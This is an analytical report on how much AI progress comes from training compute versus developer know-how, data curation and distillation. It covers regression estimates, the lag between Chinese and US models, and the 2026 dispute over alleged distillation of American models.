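The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers after a correction for lucky guesses. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. As compute grows, scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. Taking log-odds straightens the curve, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the log-odds.

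The regression groups models by release date into three periods of nine to twelve months. The period effect is the same for every model in a period and captures progress that all developers share. The *developer effect* is the part of a model's performance explained by who built it, after allowing for compute and release date. It is estimated for each of ten well-known developers, relative to a baseline of small developers. The residual is the part of a single model's performance that compute, period and developer don't explain.

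Economists estimate a single firm's productivity as a residual, as they do for a whole economy. Here the benchmark score replaces the firm's output, and compute replaces its capital and labour. The period effect corresponds to productivity growth across an industry, and the developer effect to one firm's lasting advantage over its rivals.

The bias that Whitfill found in the industry-wide regression also affects this one, because a company may use more compute when its methods are working well. Developer effects remove only the part of this bias that comes from a company's constant advantage. If a company has an unusually good year and uses more compute that year, the regression will still overstate the effect of compute.

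### From log-odds to compute

The coefficient of 0.789 means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect for the latest models is 0.692. Dividing this by 0.789 gives 0.877 of a tenfold increase in compute. Since 10^0.877 is 7.5, the newer methods have the same effect as 7.5 times the compute. Any other effect converts by the same formula, 10^(effect / 0.789).

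The coefficient on compute is in an exponent, so small errors in it can change the estimated gain a lot. Moving the coefficient by one standard error (0.192) in either direction, with the period effect held fixed, changes the gain from 7.5-fold to 5-fold or 14-fold.

The timing of the shared gain is also odd. The effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, which ended in June 2024, so the regression shows no further shared progress in the last nine months of the data. When Mertens and colleagues include only the 122 models from major developers, the effect for the latest period converts to only about 2.2-fold and is not statistically different from zero. The 7.5-fold figure is best read as a rough total for a very mixed group of models.

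The developer effects convert as follows. The ranges come from the published standard errors, again with the coefficient on compute held at 0.789.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Equivalent multiple of compute | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 61 | 37–99 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
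| Anthropic | 0.74 | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 0.63 | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2 | 0.6–8 |

Nvidia and Microsoft are each estimated to be about 61 times as efficient as small developers, and both estimates are fairly precise. The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that their estimates are almost uninformative, probably because nearly all their models in the data are very large, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of the company from the effect of size. These three are among the main targets of frontier AI laws, so the best evidence of company know-how comes from developers that mostly matter less to regulators.

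Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as that developer's model at the 10th percentile. Some of this spread probably reflects skill and luck in particular projects. It also reflects specialised models, changes in the company's methods over time, and any errors in the compute figures.

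### Why scale dominates and know-how still matters

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They also find that the compute needed for a modest fixed score, 15% after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers. Both results come from the same equation applied to different pairs of models. The first compares the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second compares the first major-developer model to pass 15%, Google's Flan-UL2, with the smallest one to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

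| Change in log-odds due to | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Residual of the single model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the frontier pair, compute grew about 5,000-fold. Shared progress was equivalent to a further 7.5-fold increase and OpenAI's advantage over Meta to about 2.2-fold, so know-how contributed about 16-fold in all, far less than compute. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its size, date and developer.

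In the low-score pair, compute fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, yet the score rose slightly. The same 7.5-fold shared gain, multiplied by Nvidia's roughly 10-fold advantage over Google, gives about 75-fold, which more than offset the cut. Know-how contributed more here than at the frontier, but not vastly more. The main difference is that a company aiming for the top score adds as much compute as it can, while a company building a cheap model cuts it.

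Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and developer effects explain 14%, while nearly half is unexplained. These results are consistent with the 80–90% figure because most of the models were not attempts to reach the frontier. Many are small developers' adaptations of published models, and 770 of the 809 derive from 211 base models. Among major developers, the share explained by compute rises to 45%.

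### How far the flaws in the data change the result

Companies that keep their models closed rarely publish the size of a model or its training data. For 16 of these models, Mertens and colleagues use estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, while Epoch AI's is 3.8 × 10^26, roughly a tenth as much. With Epoch AI's figures, compute grew about 470-fold between the two frontier models instead of 5,000-fold, and it accounts for about 83% of the improvement instead of more than 100%. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also disappears. The error therefore exaggerates the role of scale at the frontier, but overstating the compute of the largest models also lowers the estimated benefit of each tenfold increase, which partly offsets the exaggeration.

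Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without those 16 models and report that scale still dominates. The best remaining model is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which they enter at 10^25.8 FLOP. Epoch AI gives 3.3 × 10^24, about 19 times less. Mertens and colleagues probably used the total parameter count in the compute formula instead of the active count. DeepSeek's R1 model, which it built on V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), so using the total would inflate the result 18-fold.

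This correction changes the conclusion for DeepSeek-V3, which took only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At 0.789 per tenfold increase in compute, that adds 0.48 to the log-odds. The actual scores, 30.2% for Llama 2 70B and 73.2% for DeepSeek-V3, differ by 1.84 in log-odds, so compute explains about a quarter of the improvement. The published breakdown of this comparison is too inconsistent to establish compute's share, because its parts add up to 1.2 while its stated total is 2.5. DeepSeek's developer effect of 2.3-fold is probably too low for the same reason.

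A second limitation is that the data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues had no figures for these models' *inference compute*, the computing used to run a model after training. Adding back the ten excluded models lowers the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, although training compute remains the largest factor.

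Progress since then supports the same conclusion. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Leaving out reasoning models therefore overstates how much training compute now matters. Some of the difference comes from inference compute rather than know-how, but a threshold on training compute doesn't account for either.

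The compute formula biases the estimates in the opposite direction, because it omits any compute used to make a model's training data or to train a larger model that taught it. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training what was left on the larger model's outputs. Training that larger model on 8 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, nearly 300 times the figure for Minitron and more than Flan-UL2 used. Distillation can therefore make compute used on another model look like know-how. This may also explain part of Microsoft's 61-fold effect, because its small Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written. The developer effects therefore overstate what a company can do from scratch with a given number of chips.

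Relying on one benchmark probably inflates these estimates further. A company that trains for multiple-choice tests will look skilled on MMLU-Pro whether or not its models are better at anything else. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, the shared gain is 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold, and the spread between models of one company is 186-fold rather than 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers targeted mathematics.

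A benchmark also has a ceiling, which may hide part of what the largest models can do. Among the larger half of major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. At the lower rate, even a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain only about two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The lower rate understates the effect of scale if it results from the ceiling or from overstated compute figures. But if returns to compute really do fall that fast, the headline share attributed to scale is too high.

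Under each of these corrections alone, scale still accounts for at least two-thirds of GPT-4.5's improvement. For DeepSeek-V3, then the best open-weight model in the data (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), know-how and borrowed capability together contributed more than compute. So the contrast between the frontier and the models just behind it is real, and probably sharper than the published robustness check indicates.

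### Whether efficiency can replace ten times the compute

A company with less compute than its rivals would need a much better developer effect to match them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this is feasible when the gap is tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Efficiency gains narrow such a gap only if the company with less compute benefits more from them, because a method that helps both equally leaves the ratio unchanged.

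Epoch AI concludes that richer companies probably innovate faster than poorer ones. Testing new methods takes compute, and experiments use most of the compute that AI companies buy. Some of the most valuable methods, like the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. Richer companies can also pay more for talent: Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, both of which have a lot of compute. However, scarcity gives poorer companies a reason to look for better methods. Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has said that a lack of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). Trying a risky method in a small training run also wastes less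 compute if it fails.

Copying is a more promising way to catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. However, a new training run may take three months even for a company that knows exactly what to do, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Rich companies can also copy poorer ones, especially if the poorer ones publish their models. Epoch AI cites economic evidence that when firms in similar fields raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%, which suggests that knowledge from rivals has a moderate effect.

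The last option, training on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, does favour the poorer company. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. Considering all three options, Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute at the frontier, though it says the evidence is limited.

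The argument is more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. A threefold compute saving from using a rival's outputs and a twofold saving from copying methods would multiply to sixfold if they were independent, which would cover most of a tenfold gap. They probably aren't fully independent, since combined improvements in experiments have often fallen short of the product of their separate gains. The tenfold gap also refers to a company's whole compute budget, and a company with a tenth of the compute can still put a much larger share of it into one final training run.

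### How close the followers are in late 2026

Moonshot AI appears to have matched an earlier frontier model with less than a tenth of the compute for a single training run. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about eleven times as much, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot had not matched the current frontier, because by the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored almost 154.

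Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, came much closer in July 2026. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but K3 immediately beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Edwards and Emberson (2026) do something similar with the Epoch index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, as does the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) for Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses its own set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results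 Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*, measures only computer hacking.

| Models | Date | Measure | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (US, open) | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
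| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (China, open) | Mid-2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months | Clark |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open models, average | January–May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Best Chinese models, average | Since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months (4–14) | Epoch AI |

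Most recent estimates fall between three and eight months, with no steady trend. The UK institute's gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, while Edwards and Emberson found a slightly wider gap than Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the whole history with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

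We can convert a lag in months into a rough multiple of compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 10-fold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, a four-month lag equals a 2.2-fold difference in effective compute. If software alone improves 10-fold a year and physical compute also grows fourfold, the difference is 3.4-fold. A company that has a tenth of the leader's compute but trails by only four months has therefore made up the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 5 through efficiency. This agrees well with Epoch AI's guess that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold.

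Kimi K3 is not a clean test of this because Moonshot also made it very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, though it activates only a small part of them at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* credits better design, training and data with about a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency over Kimi K2, well below tenfold. scaling01 argues that K3 may be as large as some of the American models it beat, so beating them is weak evidence of efficiency. K3.1 Pro, released in October, starts from the same base model, and Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot improved it mainly with substantially more reinforcement learning. The formula Mertens and colleagues use would miss that extra compute and count the improvement as know-how.

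Scarce compute can also leave a company unable to run nearly as many copies of its model as a rival can, even when the two models score equally well on benchmarks. After the launch of K3.1 Pro, users complained that their subscriptions ran out after a few complex tasks, and Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes research and customer service competing for the same chips.

Measuring lags from when the leaders reached a given score also understates how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' current level. scaling01 projected in July that Chinese developers would take about 7 to 12 months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model to which access was restricted at the time. The leaders may have stronger models that they have not released at all, which would make every lag in the table too short.

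The gap is wider in some of the abilities that concern legislators most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Yet K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, only four publicly released closed models had finished it.

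## Data selection, synthetic data and learning from other models' outputs

A developer effect reflects a company's data as well as its methods, so it can't show how much the data alone contributes. To measure that, researchers have to change the data and hold everything else fixed.

### How data work turns into capability

Training uses the same compute on every token, so a developer gains if the model learns more from each one. The most basic way to achieve this is to filter the data. Much of the public web consists of menus, adverts and spam. A small model typically scores each page by how closely it resembles text known to be useful, and the developer keeps the best pages. If a model would learn almost nothing from half the tokens in a collection, replacing them with useful ones doubles the useful text it trains on for the same compute.

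Developers also remove duplicates, because the web holds many copies of the same pages and a model trained on all of them wastes compute memorising them. Repeating good text on purpose does much less harm. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly. If that holds, a developer with 4 trillion tokens of excellent text can train on about 16 trillion with little loss of quality, but a run of 40 trillion would need weaker text too. This limit is probably one reason strict filtering helps small runs more than large ones.

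Next, the developer chooses the mixture, meaning the share of training that goes to each kind of data, such as code, mathematics, books or ordinary web pages. With a fixed compute budget, training on more code means training on less of something else, so a mixture that is better for one purpose can be worse for another.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes or rewrites for training, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, calls it arguably the most useful day-to-day method of improving models. Much of this work uses a lot of computing to produce a small amount of very good text. The Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours to produce synthetic data.

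The computing used to generate synthetic data falls outside the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest includes synthetic data, but companies rarely disclose the breakdown. The percentages also measure spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to perform fewer operations per dollar than final runs do.

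Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. The developer supplies a task, the tools for working on it and an automatic check of the result, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. The model generates the training text itself by making many attempts at the task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of preparing data for the later stages of training, especially prompts that come with a carefully designed environment for the model to work in.

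### Changing only the data

In a controlled data experiment, researchers train the same model twice with the same settings and number of tokens, but on different text, then give both versions the same tests. When models differ in size, training them on the same number of tokens takes different amounts of compute, so researchers have to choose whether to match tokens or compute. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) makes both comparisons, one with 3.3 billion tokens per model and one with 6.01 × 10^18 FLOP per model. When compute is fixed, a model half as large gets twice as many tokens.

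Researchers express the result as a compute-equivalent gain by training on the old data with several compute budgets and finding the budget that matches the score from the new data. They usually leave out the compute used to filter or write the new data, which overstates the gain from elaborate methods.

Two public projects made this design standard in 2024. DataComp-LM gave all entrants the same pool of web text and the same training recipes, so they competed only on their choice of data. FineWeb released about 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text and tested the filtering steps by training small models. Researchers now use both mainly as starting points. For example, slowrun, a 2026 benchmark, limits training data to a fixed sample of 100 million FineWeb tokens but allows almost unlimited compute, to test how much a model can learn from very little text.

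Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data came from experiments of this kind. The gain averages about 1.5-fold a year over the six years their text collections span, compared with about 1.24-fold a year from better training recipes.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) finds that curating pre-training data makes vision-language models, which take images as well as text, much more accurate. It compares pairs of models that differ only in whether their pre-training data was curated. The curated models gave shorter answers, and answer length affects both accuracy and cost, so the researchers compared accuracy at equal length. Curation raised it by an average of 17.55 percentage points. The gain was 16.7 points for models with 1 billion parameters, 15.6 points at 2 billion and 21.2 points at 4 billion, with no sign of shrinking over this small range. The curated data came from Datology,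 a company that sells data curation, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing. Converting the gain into a compute saving would also require knowing how accuracy rises with compute on the same tests.

*Advancement or Acceleration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of mixing training data for language models and found almost no effect. It trained one model on equal amounts of text from each of the seven sources in SlimPajama, a public collection, and five others on mixtures chosen by published optimisation methods. It measured each model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss. A perplexity of 20 means the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens.

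The equal mixture scored 19.71 on average (lower is better), and the five optimised ones scored between 19.66 and 20.17, with a margin of error of about 0.15. Only two beat the equal mixture, by 0.05 or less. Some of the mixtures changed what the models were good at. The DoGE method cut perplexity on one set of general web text from 49.7 to 42.4 but raised it on code from 5.2 to 6.7.

### When better data raises the ceiling

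Wang and colleagues distinguish two effects of data curation. Acceleration lets a model reach the same performance with less data, while advancement improves the best performance the model could ever reach. The gain from acceleration fades as the training budget grows, because a model trained on uncurated data eventually catches up.

Data selection can improve results even with unlimited data only if the training data differ from the tasks the developer cares about. If the two match, training on enough uncurated data already minimises the error on those tasks, so no selection can do better. Wang and colleagues show this in a very simple network whose behaviour they can calculate exactly. When the network had to do equally well on an easy and a hard subject, extra training on the hard one helped at small training budgets, but the advantage disappeared as the budget grew. When the training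 examples pointed in a slightly wrong direction, dropping the worst of them improved the result even with unlimited data.

They also propose a test that takes little compute and can be run before curating data. The developer trains one model on uncurated data, compares its loss on that data with its loss on the target tasks, and corrects for one kind of text being harder to predict than the other. A clear difference suggests that curation could bring a lasting gain. In the SlimPajama experiment the difference was close to zero, which is consistent with the weak results. However, a small difference doesn't prove that the data match the target tasks, because very different texts can have similar losses.

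The SlimPajama experiment left little for data mixing to correct, because it scored the models on the same seven sources they were trained on, weighted equally. Commercial developers usually have much more to correct, because they want a model that can program or use tools, and ordinary web text contains few good examples of either. The experiment therefore gives fair reason to be wary of elaborate mixing formulas, but it is weak evidence that data work in general achieves little.

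The distinction also affects how far a measured gain can be extrapolated, because a compute-equivalent gain includes both effects. If most of the gain is acceleration, a fourfold compute saving in a small experiment may be much less than fourfold at 10^26 FLOP.

### How this compares with the threefold estimate

Based on published studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that data selection gave at most a threefold gain. They judged this figure "highly uncertain" and left it out of their totals, along with an estimated 1.68-fold gain from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the two gains could account for up to fivefold of the 6.5-fold gap between their reconstructed total and the 22,000-fold gain in the older regression. The true contribution is probably smaller, because combined gains seldom reach the full product of the separate ones.

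Differences in the periods covered and the tests used may explain part of the gap between the threefold limit and Patel and Han's 12-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cover the years to 2023, whereas Patel and Han's collections run to 2025. Patel and Han also scored their models on benchmarks. A developer can select training text that resembles benchmark questions, which corrects the kind of mismatch Wang and colleagues describe. There is less mismatch to correct when the test is average loss on general text. A gain of a few times is a reasonable estimate for broad ability, but the gain on chosen skills can be much larger. Neither figure covers reinforcement learning tasks, for which comparable measurements are lacking.

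### Why distillation moves capability without moving hardware

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. In the original 2015 method, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible output. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide enough of these probabilities, so most distillation today trains the student on the teacher's finished text, which is a form of synthetic data.

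The teacher's developer has already done the work of discovering how to solve the problems, so the student only has to learn from the written solutions. To distill its R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples averaging around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. As plain text, that would fit on a memory stick. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

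The student was Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. Distillation therefore added about 0.02% to its training compute. A threshold that counts later modifications would barely register the change, so New York's original clause on distilled models, since deleted, used a separate test. But distillation doesn't replace a large training run, since the student had already used about as much compute as R1, which Epoch AI puts at 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

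Distillation is most attractive to companies that are short of chips, because the teacher model's owner does the computing. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because one expensive query can be used repeatedly (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model.

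### Measured gains and what doesn't transfer

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, so the results show how much of the ability smaller student models retain. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
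| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, but it scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. A regulator who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate what a tiny student can do. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

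The evidence for a broad range of abilities is patchier. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation as one of several methods, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest they have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models. In head-to-head comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Olmo 3's saving is in data and the mini models' saving is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold but less than tenfold saving seems reasonable on this evidence, though a careful experiment could easily change it.

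Small student models lose breadth because a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests of recall, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Tuning for particular benchmarks may also account for more of distilled models' scores.

Choosing a teacher takes skill too. Lambert notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student worse, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. Sometimes a student overtakes its teacher. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus partly because it had learned from Opus. This doesn't quite contradict Epoch AI's view that distillation alone can't push a developer past its teacher, since Anthropic was also improving Sonnet in other ways.

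Reinforcement learning further limits how much distillation can help. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute at this stage. Another model's attempts can give it a good start but can't replace its own. According to natolambert, distillation's share of final performance has shrunk as developers have expanded reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to help most when a company enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

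### The dispute over American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic alleged a larger case involving operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October, covers this case alongside the first three and notes that all the figures are Anthropic's own and that nobody has verified them independently.

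| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

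Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and he thinks a set ten times that size would be very reasonable, so a collection this large could meaningfully improve a model. On his assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. He calls DeepSeek's use negligible, but the upper figure is nearly the size of the set DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models. A better reason to expect a small effect is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and so had less to gain.

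The White House accused China of industrial-scale campaigns in an April memo, Axios reported. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named the four companies above, along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the practice dates back to at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026).

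Chinese officials have given two somewhat different answers. Reuters reports that in talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking any actual evidence and argued that many American companies distill Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry.

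Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that an American company, Thinking Machines, also used synthetic data from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. The legal complaint is therefore about permission, which makes no difference to measuring capability, because a student model learns just as much from text whether or not its developer was allowed to use it.

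### How much of the catch-up each side credits to distillation

None of the parties gives a percentage for distillation's contribution. Anthropic attributes the Chinese companies' advances "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies went further, writing in a passage quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

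Independent researchers mostly put the share lower. Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities in the later stages of training, and points to their strong published work on reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from frontier models is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but calls the overall effect "oversold" and says losing access probably wouldn't hamper Chinese developers much. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, take distillation more seriously. They ask whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down, and single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and policy could reduce it.

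The Chinese ministry's best argument is that some Chinese models came out so soon after the American ones that they could hardly have learned from them. Lambert agrees that Claude Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3. But a developer can learn from older American models and react quickly to new ones. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

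From a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, SCSP estimates that the American lead over China was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points by November 2025. Distillation since at least 2024 could have helped narrow the gap, but it evidently didn't stop the gap from widening again. SCSP cautions that the narrowing doesn't prove distillation caused it, because benchmark scores don't distinguish what a company learned from rivals from what it worked out itself.

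Spending patterns don't distinguish them either. A company that learns from its rivals should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares, though Denain and Wu consider the 12% figure a lower bound.

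By the rough calculation in the previous section, followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute had made up a factor of about 3 to 5 through efficiency. A several-fold saving from distillation could account for all of this, but so could a combination of copied methods and original work. The published evidence therefore doesn't establish the official claim that distillation is the main cause. But the claim that it hardly matters is difficult to reconcile with how much companies have apparently invested in it.

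A loss of access would be a better test. 祁 (2026) observes in *美国大模型为何再度领先* that American companies are now trying to stop rivals from learning from their models' outputs, and the gap appears to have widened. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, in twelfth place. But the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version of the index, before Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October to add harder reasoning, real software engineering and more questions that it keeps private. Private questions are harder to train for, so the drop may partly reflect tuning to the old benchmarks, or the new tests may cover work at which American models were already better. Either could be true even if Chinese developers lost nothing when access tightened.

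### What to ask about a model's data

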